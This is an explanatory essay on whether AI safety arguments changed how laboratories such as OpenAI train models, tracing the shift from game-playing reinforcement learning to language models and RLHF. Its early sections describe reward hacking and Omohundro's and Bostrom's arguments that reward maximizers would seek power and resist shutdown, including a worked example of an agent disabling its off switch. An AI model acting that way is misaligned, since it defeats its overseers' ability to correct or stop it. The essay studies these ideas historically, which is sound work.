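# Have safety arguments changed how AI laboratories train their models?

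## The question, the two shifts in training, and how influence can be tested

An AI system gets most of its abilities from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network so that the network does better on some measure. A laboratory's training paradigm is the main method it uses to train its strongest systems. Since the early 2010s, the leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have changed paradigm twice. Around 2018 to 2022, they moved from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, to large language models, which learn by predicting text. From about 2023, they brought back reinforcement learning on a large scale and applied it to those language models.

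Before either change, a small number of philosophers and computer scientists, some of them inside the laboratories, had argued that machines that maximize a reward could be very dangerous. One reading of the two changes is that the laboratories first moved away from a known danger and later returned to it. Another is that they did whatever worked best at the time. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how the methods work, what danger the critics had in mind, and what would count as evidence that an argument changed a decision.

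### Learning from reward and learning from text

In reinforcement learning (RL) the learner, or agent, acts in an environment. For DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) the environment was an emulator of the Atari games console. At each step the agent picked one of the legal moves, the game advanced, and a reward came back from the score. The agent's goal was to make its discounted return as large as possible:

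$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points three steps away are worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ now. Since both the game and the agent's choices can involve chance, training aims at an average. The general goal, as *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) puts it, is to find the policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the agent chooses actions) that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards:

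$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Nobody tells the agent which moves are good. The Atari agent mostly took the move it currently rated highest but, with a small probability, took a random one, so it could find sources of reward that its designers had never thought of. Because a reward may arrive many steps after the move that led to it, training favours agents that make moves early on that lead to reward later.

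Pretraining has no environment and no score. The network reads a very large body of writing and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper behind OpenAI's first GPT model, maximized the sum of the log-probabilities that the network gave to the tokens that really came next. With the sign flipped, that is a loss to minimize:

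$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

The $u_i$ are the tokens, $k$ is how many earlier tokens the network receives as input, and $\Theta$ is its adjustable settings. If the network gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the probability is only 0.01, it adds 4.6. The training text for that first model was a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, all complete before training began, so the network's outputs could not change the next word, and it could not lower its loss by steering events. Much of the hope that language models might be safer than game-playing agents rests on this difference.

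Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Radford and colleagues used labelled examples, such as pairs of sentences with the label "contradiction". Three passes through the examples were enough for most tasks, and the resulting models beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 benchmarks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead fine-tunes a model with rewards, which come from a model of people's preferences. The same network can be trained first as a language model and then to maximize reward, as today's strongest models are.

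### The two shifts in order

- **December 2013.** DeepMind's Atari paper shows a neural network learning several video games from reward.
- **Around 2017.** OpenAI sees consistent gains from larger computers in game-playing, robotics and language modelling, and settles on a few directions that scale well. This is the account of its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*.
- **2018.** Radford and colleagues publish the recipe of pretraining followed by fine-tuning.
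- **2018 to 2023.** Laboratories scale up pretraining. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4 its amount grew by a factor of 1,000,000, according to the essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.
- **Mid-2023.** An OpenAI project with the name "RLSlow" gives the first results that convince Pachocki that the training of reasoning models will scale.
- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI releases a preview of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" with teaching the model to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

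The two shifts have no sharp boundaries, and the return to RL did not undo the move to language models, since laboratories kept pretraining and added RL on top of it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a commercial background for that return: after GPT-4, scaling up pretraining brought notably little progress, and OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, which had used ten times more pretraining. Performance could therefore explain the second shift without reference to safety, and any claim that safety arguments influenced it has to be weighed against that explanation.

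### Why reward maximizers looked dangerous

The theoretical worry arises because people cannot express everything they care about as a number, so the reward is always a stand-in for what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can go wrong with the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can get that reward by disabling its vision. The second failure is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended.

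One of their cases can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards the robot for each litre it uses. The owner, however, wants clean rooms at little expense, scored as one point for each room cleaned minus one for each litre of bleach used.

| What the robot does | Reward (litres of bleach) | Rooms cleaned | True value |
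|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans five rooms | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleans ten rooms | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Cleans ten rooms with double the bleach | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Pours the tank down the drain | 20 | 0 | −20 |

A weak robot that can find only the top three options will look perfectly well designed, since the reward ranks those options exactly as the owner would. If it can search a little further, it wastes some bleach. If it can search further still, it finds the drain, which has by far the highest reward and the worst result. The robot has become better at its job as the reward defines it, without any malfunction, so the critics expected the problem to grow with ability. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

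Amodei and colleagues supported this with real cases as well as thought experiments. RL agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches, and an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. They also identified causes other than a badly chosen measure. If the reward is itself a neural network, an agent can find errors in it. Any reward is also computed in physical hardware, such as a sensor or chip, which a capable enough agent could tamper with. They acknowledged that in the simple systems of 2016, designers could often catch such failures in testing and fix them.

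The argument that a robot's goal could lead to catastrophe, and not just to a nuisance like wasted bleach, came from earlier work on what almost any goal gives a system reason to do. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, uses a seemingly harmless example, a chess-playing robot. It argues that a sufficiently powerful one will act to prevent being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and will try to get more computing power, because that would help it play better. Omohundro's later *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each of these inferences to a conditional of the same form: if your goal is to play good chess and an action serves that goal, you should take the action.

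A calculation with discounted returns illustrates the same point. An agent that earns 1 point per step forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$, has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If someone will switch it off after five steps, its return is only about 4.1. Suppose the agent can disable the switch but immediately loses 3 points by doing so. Its return is then $10 - 3 = 7$, which is more than 4.1, so an agent that maximizes return disables the switch even though the reward contains no term for survival.

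The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its general form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated two theses. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals, because these help with a wide range of final goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring better aims. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public and added the danger of a goal fulfilled too literally. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one of its chapters, gives the example of an AI that people ask to make them smile and that does so by acting on their facial muscles. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe would be the default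 outcome of building a superintelligent machine.

Two gaps in this chain of reasoning matter for the history. The RL objective describes what training selects for, but the trained network may not itself represent reward or pursue it. The shutdown step also requires an agent that can understand its off switch and reach it, which an Atari-playing agent limited to joystick moves cannot do. Someone at a laboratory in 2017 could therefore accept the whole theory and still think it had no bearing on the laboratory's own systems.

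Omohundro's argument isn't specific to RL. His lecture applies it to any system that takes actions to reach a goal, "whether it is built from neural nets, production systems, theorem provers" or anything else. Amodei and colleagues named the rise of RL as one reason for growing concern, along with more complex environments and more autonomy, but they proposed research into remedies such as capping the reward, combining several rewards, and planting deliberate loopholes as trip wires. Omohundro proposed careful design. Neither told laboratories to stop using RL, so anyone who credits these texts with the first shift has to show that somebody concluded from them that laboratories should.

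### Avoiding one thing, building another, or just being there

The extra conclusion is a negative argument that reward maximizers are dangerous and should be avoided. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from late 2024 on the forum LessWrong, is a recent version. It argues that laboratories should stay with plain language models and get more out of them by adding software such as web search. The post's concern is that outcome-based RL, which rewards only the final result, would push models to plan ahead and to write any reasoning that leads to the answer, whether or not it reflects how they got there. It makes an exception for RLHF, on the view that RLHF mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has.

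A machine-learning researcher in the comments had similar fears but reached nearly the opposite view. For any given level of ability, the researcher preferred a weaker text generator that reasons in readable words, with RL to improve the reasoning, to a stronger one whose reasoning is all hidden. The author rejected the premise of a given level, because the priority was to avoid reaching a dangerous level at all. They disagreed mostly about whether laboratories can hold back. If competition will push laboratories to a certain level anyway, the researcher's comparison is the relevant one; otherwise, the author's priority is. A laboratory could therefore adopt RL and sincerely cite safety as a reason.

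There is also a positive argument for building language models, which is that they can learn human values. *307th's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous forum writer, lists the advantages. Language models take in human knowledge and values long before they are capable enough to seize power, and people can talk to them, and even ask for their help, while still working on making them safe. But 307th wrote this in hindsight, and opened with "We got lucky in a lot of ways with the LLM paradigm." If the benefit was luck, nobody chose the method to get it, so this argument did not influence the choice.

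The two arguments would leave different evidence of their influence. A laboratory acting on the negative argument would cancel RL projects or decline to start them, while one acting on the positive argument would put money and people into language models and give safety as the reason. A laboratory might do either without the other.

Both differ from the mere presence of worried people. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with John Schulman and others, worked at Google Brain in 2016, and Schulman worked at OpenAI. People in both places therefore knew the argument well, but that does not show that it changed any budget. A researcher who fears reward maximizers may keep training them to study them, or because they believe someone less careful would otherwise do it.

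### Four tests

A safety argument can also affect training at different levels. It might change the paradigm, for instance by leading a laboratory to move from game-playing agents to models trained on text. It might change only a detail within a paradigm, such as whether the reward depends on each step of a model's reasoning or just the answer. Or it might change only the pace, for instance by delaying a larger training run. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others, since a company can alter what its rewards measure without reconsidering whether to use rewards.

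Political scientists use process tracing for this kind of problem. The method tries to explain a single decision by examining evidence from within the case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts such evidence by what it can prove. Failing a "hoop" test rules a hypothesis out, but passing does not confirm it. A "smoking gun" confirms a hypothesis, but its absence does not rule the hypothesis out. A "straw in the wind" only makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and not all of the four tests below fit neatly into one.

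The timing test is whether the argument came before the decision. This is a hoop test, which an argument must pass to have influenced the decision but can pass without having done so. The general case against reward maximizers passes for both shifts, since Omohundro's lecture dates from 2008 and *Concrete Problems* from 2016, but arguments that early would pass whether or not they had any influence. The test is more informative for the positive argument, which people may have thought of only after language models had begun to succeed.

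The stated-reason test is whether the people who made the decision gave the argument as their reason at the time. An internal memo that nobody expected to publish would be nearly conclusive evidence. A launch announcement is much weaker evidence, because citing safety makes the company look good. Failure to mention the argument is only weak evidence against influence, since companies leave many of their reasons unstated.

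The cost test is whether the safety argument went against what performance or money favoured. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that uses Bayes' rule to treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. A rough calculation of this kind shows why cost matters so much. Suppose a laboratory would announce a safety reason nine times in ten if safety had influenced its decision, and six times in ten if it had not. The announcement then multiplies the odds of real influence by only $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. Now suppose the laboratory would give up revenue for its stated reason half the time if safety had influenced its decision, and one time in twenty if it had not. Giving up the revenue then multiplies the odds by $0.5/0.05 = 10$.

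Few cases are this clear. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment (getting AI to do what people would want) has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole, and gives RLHF as an example. When a change in training serves both safety and usefulness, the cost test cannot show which one led to it. A failure on this test is therefore inconclusive and doesn't show that safety arguments had no influence.

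The counterfactual test is whether the laboratory would have chosen differently without the argument. This is the question that matters most, but nobody can observe the answer, so the nearest substitute is comparison. If a rival with little interest in safety made the same change at about the same time, the argument was probably not necessary. If the laboratory had planned to do something else until someone raised the objection, the argument may have been necessary. The 2019 addendum also warns that competing explanations can be true together. A safety argument can be early, sincere and openly stated and still make no difference, because the laboratory would have made the change for the sake of performance alone.

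### Documents and memories

Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from interviews and essays from years later, and research on business executives suggests that such accounts can be unreliable. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. The two accounts did not match in 58 percent of cases. The errors appeared systematic, and Golden attributed them to faulty memory or a wish to show the past in a good light.

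Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined Golden's study and concluded, less pessimistically, that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure behind them is reliable enough. Documents have faults too. People record selectively, so minutes may keep the main points but lose the discussion around them, and archives should be supplemented with interviews and memoirs where possible, according to slides from a 2014 conference of EGOS, the European association of organization scholars. Historians still give priority to documents from the time because, without them, it is easy to take whatever an interviewee says at face value (EGOS 2014).

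A document from 2018 has one advantage over a later recollection, which is that its writer did not know language models would succeed. Pachocki's essay, written nine years after the events it describes, lists the projects that persuaded OpenAI to bet on scale around 2017 and calls the work on language the most notable of them "in retrospect". It also gives the motive for the bet, that scaling was the only way to stay at the frontier and to influence what advanced AI would do to the world. That motive combines ambition and concern, and a reader cannot tell from the essay which of them drove the decision. A plan or an email from 2017 might show this. Without one, a recollection like Pachocki's is a useful lead about motive but weak proof of it. It becomes stronger evidence when several people who had different things to gain remember the same thing.

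## OpenAI's move from game-playing agents to language models, 2015–2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and much of its best-known early work used reinforcement learning. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. Agents operated these much as a person would, by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Other projects trained agents to play Dota 2, a multiplayer battle game, and to control a robotic hand. Yet by the middle of 2020 OpenAI's most important system was GPT-3, which had learned by predicting text.

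There are two versions of the claim that safety concerns caused this change. In the first, OpenAI chose text prediction to avoid building dangerous RL agents. In the second, OpenAI's safety researchers made language models larger because they wanted machines that could discuss human values and learn from people's feedback. The two versions are easy to confuse, but they imply nearly opposite attitudes to RL.

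### What the game-playing agents taught OpenAI

In August 2017 an OpenAI agent beat a top Dota 2 player at a competition in Seattle. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports testimony about the win from a 2026 trial in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the jury that the win had felt like proof that RL could take on "an enormously complex task". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, drew the broader lesson that progress in AI needs a big computer, because the brain is a big computer.

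Szymon Sidor, who helped build OpenAI's Dota agent, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the work was engineering. The team took algorithms it had already implemented and tried to scale them up. If so, the agent's win was evidence for scale at least as much as for reinforcement learning, and it could also encourage researchers who worked on text.

The win also started an argument about money. Altman recalled that Musk, right after the match, wanted OpenAI to find a way to raise far more capital. Sutskever traced the first talk of creating a for-profit company to the same win. These are memories from nearly nine years later, when OpenAI's leaders were defending themselves against a lawsuit about money and had a reason to stress how expensive AI is. That motive doesn't apply to an email Musk sent to the co-founders in 2018, in which he wrote that even several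 hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Musk left the board that year, and OpenAI had to look for another backer.

OpenAI does not appear to have been backing away from RL during this period. It moved from one-on-one Dota 2 matches to teams of five agents, which beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In October 2019, it showed the robotic hand solving a Rubik's Cube.

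### Radford's experiments with text

The work that led to GPT started out much smaller. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Sutskever and three colleagues at OpenAI published *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*. They had trained a network of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next character. Training took a month on four graphics processors. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to the values of those units to see whether the network had learned anything useful about the reviews.

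The network had learned to detect sentiment. The classifier scored 91.8 percent on a standard test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, against a previous best of 90.2 percent. With only 11 labelled examples, it matched an older system that had needed 6,920. Almost all of the information about sentiment was in one unit, and the researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by overwriting that unit's value. The network plausibly learned sentiment because knowing whether a reviewer liked the product makes it easier to predict what comes next in the review.

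The result surprised Radford and the others. They cared about it because labelled data is expensive, and a network that learns good internal representations from raw data needs few labels. They also suggested that the method might work outside language, by predicting the next frame of a video.

GPT-1 followed in June 2018 and used the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced the year before. In its announcement OpenAI argued, much as it had in 2017, that large, clean, labelled datasets are expensive, whereas a method that learns from unlabelled text can grow with computing power and the supply of raw data. Radford and colleagues also open their paper by noting that labelled data is scarce.

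The announcement also describes an early sign that the model could do tasks it had not been trained for. The researchers added the word "very" to the end of sentences from film reviews and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. This method classified the sentences correctly about 80 percent of the time.

The drawbacks OpenAI listed for GPT-1 included the cost of computing, the gaps and biases in written text, and brittle behaviour on unusual inputs. OpenAI did not mention human values or the dangers of RL agents. The team had used one machine with eight processors and about five gigabytes of text, and it saw "significant room for improvement" from more of both. So the team already wanted to scale the method up, for reasons unrelated to safety.

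### GPT-2 and the demonstration for Bill Gates

In the journalist Karen Hao's account, *Empire of AI* (2025), GPT-1 attracted little attention but earned Radford a larger share of OpenAI's computing power and an ally in Dario Amodei, who had moved from Google to OpenAI and started a safety team there. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams had begun to train agents from human preferences, with a backflip in a simulated world as its test problem. Amodei wanted to try this on a more realistic problem, and language models seemed a good candidate. Radford collected a bigger and more varied dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models.

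GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network) and learned from 8 million web pages. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Radford, Amodei, Sutskever and four others called it a "direct scale-up" of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and the data. Without extra training, it could answer questions, summarize and translate, though not well. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and his co-authors said they aimed to build more general systems that would eventually need no hand-labelled training data.

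OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam. This safety argument clearly changed when OpenAI published the model, but it concerned misuse by people after release, so it has no bearing on why OpenAI was training a language model.

Many people at OpenAI had doubted that AI could advance very far through language alone, and Hao reports that GPT-2 made them reconsider. Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. Meanwhile, repeated hardware problems made the robotics team's progress slow and expensive.

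A language model also helped OpenAI win investment from Microsoft. According to Hao, the one holdout among Microsoft's leaders was its co-founder, Bill Gates. Dota 2 did not excite Gates much, and he saw no use for the robotic hand. He wanted a system that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and help with research. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to demonstrate an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded Gates just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft, which was also looking for a way to compete with Google, invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified in 2026 that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims.

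The demonstration gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to prefer language models, but only from 2019. Musk, its earlier patron, had if anything pushed it away from them. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. Investors' preferences can help explain GPT-3, but not why OpenAI built GPT-1 or GPT-2.

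### Scaling laws and the size of GPT-3

In January 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan, with Amodei, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and others at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many language models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted text. The loss, which is lower when predictions are better, fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters $N$ grew, provided that data and training time were not the limit:

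$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$, a reduction of about 5 percent. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion multiplies the loss by about 0.70. Kaplan and his colleagues found curves of the same shape for the amounts of data and computation. Before paying to train a larger model, a laboratory could now estimate how much better it would predict text.

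The model's other abilities were harder to predict. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei gave arithmetic as an example. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two- or three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion was right 70 or 80 percent of the time. The curves strengthened the case for training a very large model, but they didn't guarantee that it would be useful.

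Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful training chips then available, and by Hao's account Amodei proposed to use all of them at once. At the time, researchers considered a model large-scale if it was trained on a few dozen chips. Many people at OpenAI doubted that the plan would work, and some argued that smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable.

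Other leaders backed Amodei. Sutskever wanted to test his hypothesis about scaling transformers, Brockman to raise the company's profile, and Altman to pursue the most ambitious option available. Training GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, took about 3,640 petaflop-days of computation (one petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). This was roughly 3,800 times the 0.96 petaflop-days used to train GPT-1 two years earlier.

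Hao reports that Amodei also had a safety argument for scaling as quickly as possible. Larger models might worsen the dangers that OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2, so he wanted OpenAI to build one before other developers did and hold back its release, using the lead to make the model safe.

### Did OpenAI choose text to avoid dangerous agents?

In January 2023 a commenter on an AI safety forum stated as fact that OpenAI had worked on text generation because a capable system that mimics people would be safer than a powerful one trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on many tasks. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had led the 2017 work on human preferences, replied that this was not true. He said that Google researchers with ordinary interests in language processing had invented the transformer, that generative pretraining was a natural thing to do with it, and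 that Radford had introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI "with no relationship to alignment". The commenter looked into it and conceded. Much of OpenAI's research in those years had a vague motive of making AGI and making it good, and the commenter had mistaken this for something more specific.

Christiano also rejected the idea that language models might have stayed free of RL if nobody at OpenAI had thought of combining the two. From conversations there before he started work on RLHF, he judged this "never remotely plausible". He thought that developing GPT to keep future AIs from being agents would have been a bad strategy, because it would be an inefficient way to build AI and other people would use better methods.

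He was not a neutral witness, because his denial that anyone had designed GPT for safety undercut the complaint, made by others in the discussion, that RLHF had spoiled a safe design. But the denial also gave up credit that a safety researcher might have wanted. The posts of April 2017 and June 2018 support his account, and they are better evidence than his word because the people who wrote them had no stake in a 2023 dispute.

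A remark Altman made in the same month sounds like support for the first story. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he recalled DeepMind's work on games, in which agents "try to deceive each other and kill each other", and thought that it could have gone in a bad direction. He argued that one good thing about the path AI had taken was that people can tell a language model in plain words what they want and which values to follow.

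Altman made this remark about two months after ChatGPT's release and four and a half years after GPT-1's. He did not claim that OpenAI had chosen language for this reason. He also spoke as if only DeepMind had trained agents to fight, although OpenAI had trained its Dota 2 agents to do mainly that, and he recalled them with pride in court in 2026. He may be right that language models are the safer technology. But the remark is very weak evidence about a decision made in 2018, because he was justifying a success after the fact.

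### Feedback, human values and forecasting

There is evidence from the time for the second story. In 2019 Amodei told Hao that his team wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on", one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He had some interest in making the work look good, but nobody knew yet that language models would dominate the industry, so he was not explaining a famous success in hindsight.

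*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019) gives the same reason in print. The team, which included Amodei, Christiano and Radford, applied human feedback to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They noted that most earlier work of this kind had used simulated environments, but that people often express complex values in words, and an agent may need to talk to people before they can judge its work accurately. They therefore called feedback on language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". This is hard to reconcile with the first story, because the safety researchers wanted language models partly so that they could use RL on them.

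Amodei and several other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic published in December 2024, its co-founders recalled the same motive in stronger terms. One remembered fearing that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with people. Language models seemed to guarantee that a system would pick up such implicit knowledge. Another co-founder called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it.

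"The whole reason" is too strong, because OpenAI already expected in its GPT-1 announcement to use more data and computing power, and the only reason it gave was performance. The co-founders were also speaking as a group, at a company that presents itself as safety-minded, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among rivals would be. Their memory deserves some trust mainly because it matches what Amodei said and what Ziegler and colleagues wrote five years earlier.

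In the conversation, one co-founder adds forecasting as a further motive, explaining that the safety team did the scaling work because it thought predicting trends in AI would help people take both the team and the safety problem seriously. This explains the scaling laws rather well, since someone who can show a smooth curve can warn where it leads, but it explains GPT-3 less well. Kaplan and his colleagues had drawn their curves from models no larger than GPT-2. A model a hundred times bigger would test the forecast, but so would one ten times bigger.

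Amodei's belief in scale was also older than his interest in language models, or at least broader. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an early internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). The document listed seven things that matter in training, including the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning reward in RL. Clever new methods were not on the list. Amodei stressed that the document was not specific to language models and also covered robotics and game-playing agents, such as those for Dota 2.

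The document's date is uncertain, because Amodei places it in 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. Either way, it came before GPT-2, and in it he expected RL to scale as well as text prediction would. This is compatible with the feedback motive, because someone who thinks everything scales must still choose what to scale, and could choose based on a wish for feedback in words. But Amodei clearly did not start from the view that reward-driven training should be avoided.

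He did not later treat text prediction as safe in itself, either. In the 2022 interview he compared large models to a computing cluster, infrastructure that other work depends on. He said the models are "blank when you start off with them and probably unaligned", and that the important part is what developers do on top of them.

The second account also leaves out people outside the safety team. Radford wanted general systems that learn without labels, and Sutskever wanted to see what a big enough network would do. Neither motive depended on feedback. At most, then, the safety researchers put a great deal of work and ambition into a project that others already had reasons to expand.

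### The charge that safety researchers sped up AI

Critics of Amodei's circle mostly accept that its members cared about safety, but object to what they did about it. They argue that the group scaled GPT faster than anyone else would have, then published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 results, which showed competitors where to invest. They also say the group used feedback to make the models marketable while correcting only fairly superficial faults. They reject the argument that somebody else would have done the same, pointing out that Google had invented the transformer and had far more money, yet its leaders gave language models full priority only after ChatGPT alarmed them.

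Hao similarly found that even in Silicon Valley, no other company put unlimited sums into scaling before ChatGPT. But others were already building larger language models. In February 2020, months before GPT-3, Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was ten times larger. The critics therefore have a stronger case for blaming the group for the size of the jump than for the move toward larger models.

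Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest reply. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers may be unable to study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods, such as debate, in which models argue in front of a judge, work only on large models. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models. Anthropic admits that safety-motivated research could itself bring forward the release of dangerous technology, but holds that too much caution would also do harm, because careful researchers would then work only on systems far behind the frontier.

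This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to the largest models, but a weaker one for building a model ten times larger than any other and publishing the results. Amodei's argument about a lead does address the model's size, but it depended on holding the model back. Whatever lead GPT-3 gave OpenAI, the company used little of it to wait, publishing the paper in May 2020 and opening the model to outside developers in June.

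### How the two stories fare on the four tests

The first story, that OpenAI turned to text because of warnings about reward maximizers, does badly on every test. The warnings were old by 2017, but the claim that they caused the move appears only years later, from people who were not explaining their own decision. OpenAI gave other reasons in the GPT-1 announcement. Avoiding RL agents would have meant giving up the projects that had made OpenAI's name, but OpenAI kept them running alongside GPT-2. Radford was following results that would have looked just as good to someone who had never heard the warnings.

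The second story fits the timing of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but not the beginning of the work, because OpenAI published the sentiment neuron in April 2017, two months before Christiano, Amodei and others published their first results on learning from human preferences. The reasons given in Amodei's 2019 interview and in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues support the story fairly well. The GPT-2 announcement, which Amodei helped to write, is an exception. It presents the model as a step towards general abilities and doesn't mention learning human values.

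What OpenAI gave up to work on language models doesn't help to separate its motives. Around 2018, the work went against the judgement of many colleagues, which is some sign of conviction. After April 2019, it brought in Microsoft's money. From then on, safety, performance and funding were all reasons to work on language models, and OpenAI gave up nothing by citing any of them.

OpenAI would very probably have kept training language models without its safety team, because Radford and Sutskever wanted to and the results were good. But it might not have trained one on 10,000 chips in 2020. Colleagues were arguing for smaller steps, and Amodei, whose case for speed rested partly on safety, was the one who insisted on a large one. Others in the leadership also wanted a big model, so his argument may not have been necessary. If a safety argument changed anything about GPT-3, it made OpenAI move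 faster.

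## Human feedback: from safety project to standard training step, 2017–2023

GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often failed to do what a user wanted. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022). If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang. Such a list could plausibly appear on a web page, so the prediction was reasonable, but it was useless as an answer.

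OpenAI fixed much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its safety researchers had worked on the method since 2017, at first with simulated robots and video games. By 2023, RLHF was a standard step in training chatbots.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a model that already produces passable output, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on examples that people wrote. In the first step, the model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and paid workers called labelers choose the best. OpenAI's researchers tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Labelers found it easier to be consistent when comparing responses.

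The second step turns these choices into a reward. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response a score $r$. They assume that the scores predict people's choices according to a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula gives A a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ of being the one a labeler picks. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small, averaged over all the comparisons:

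$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

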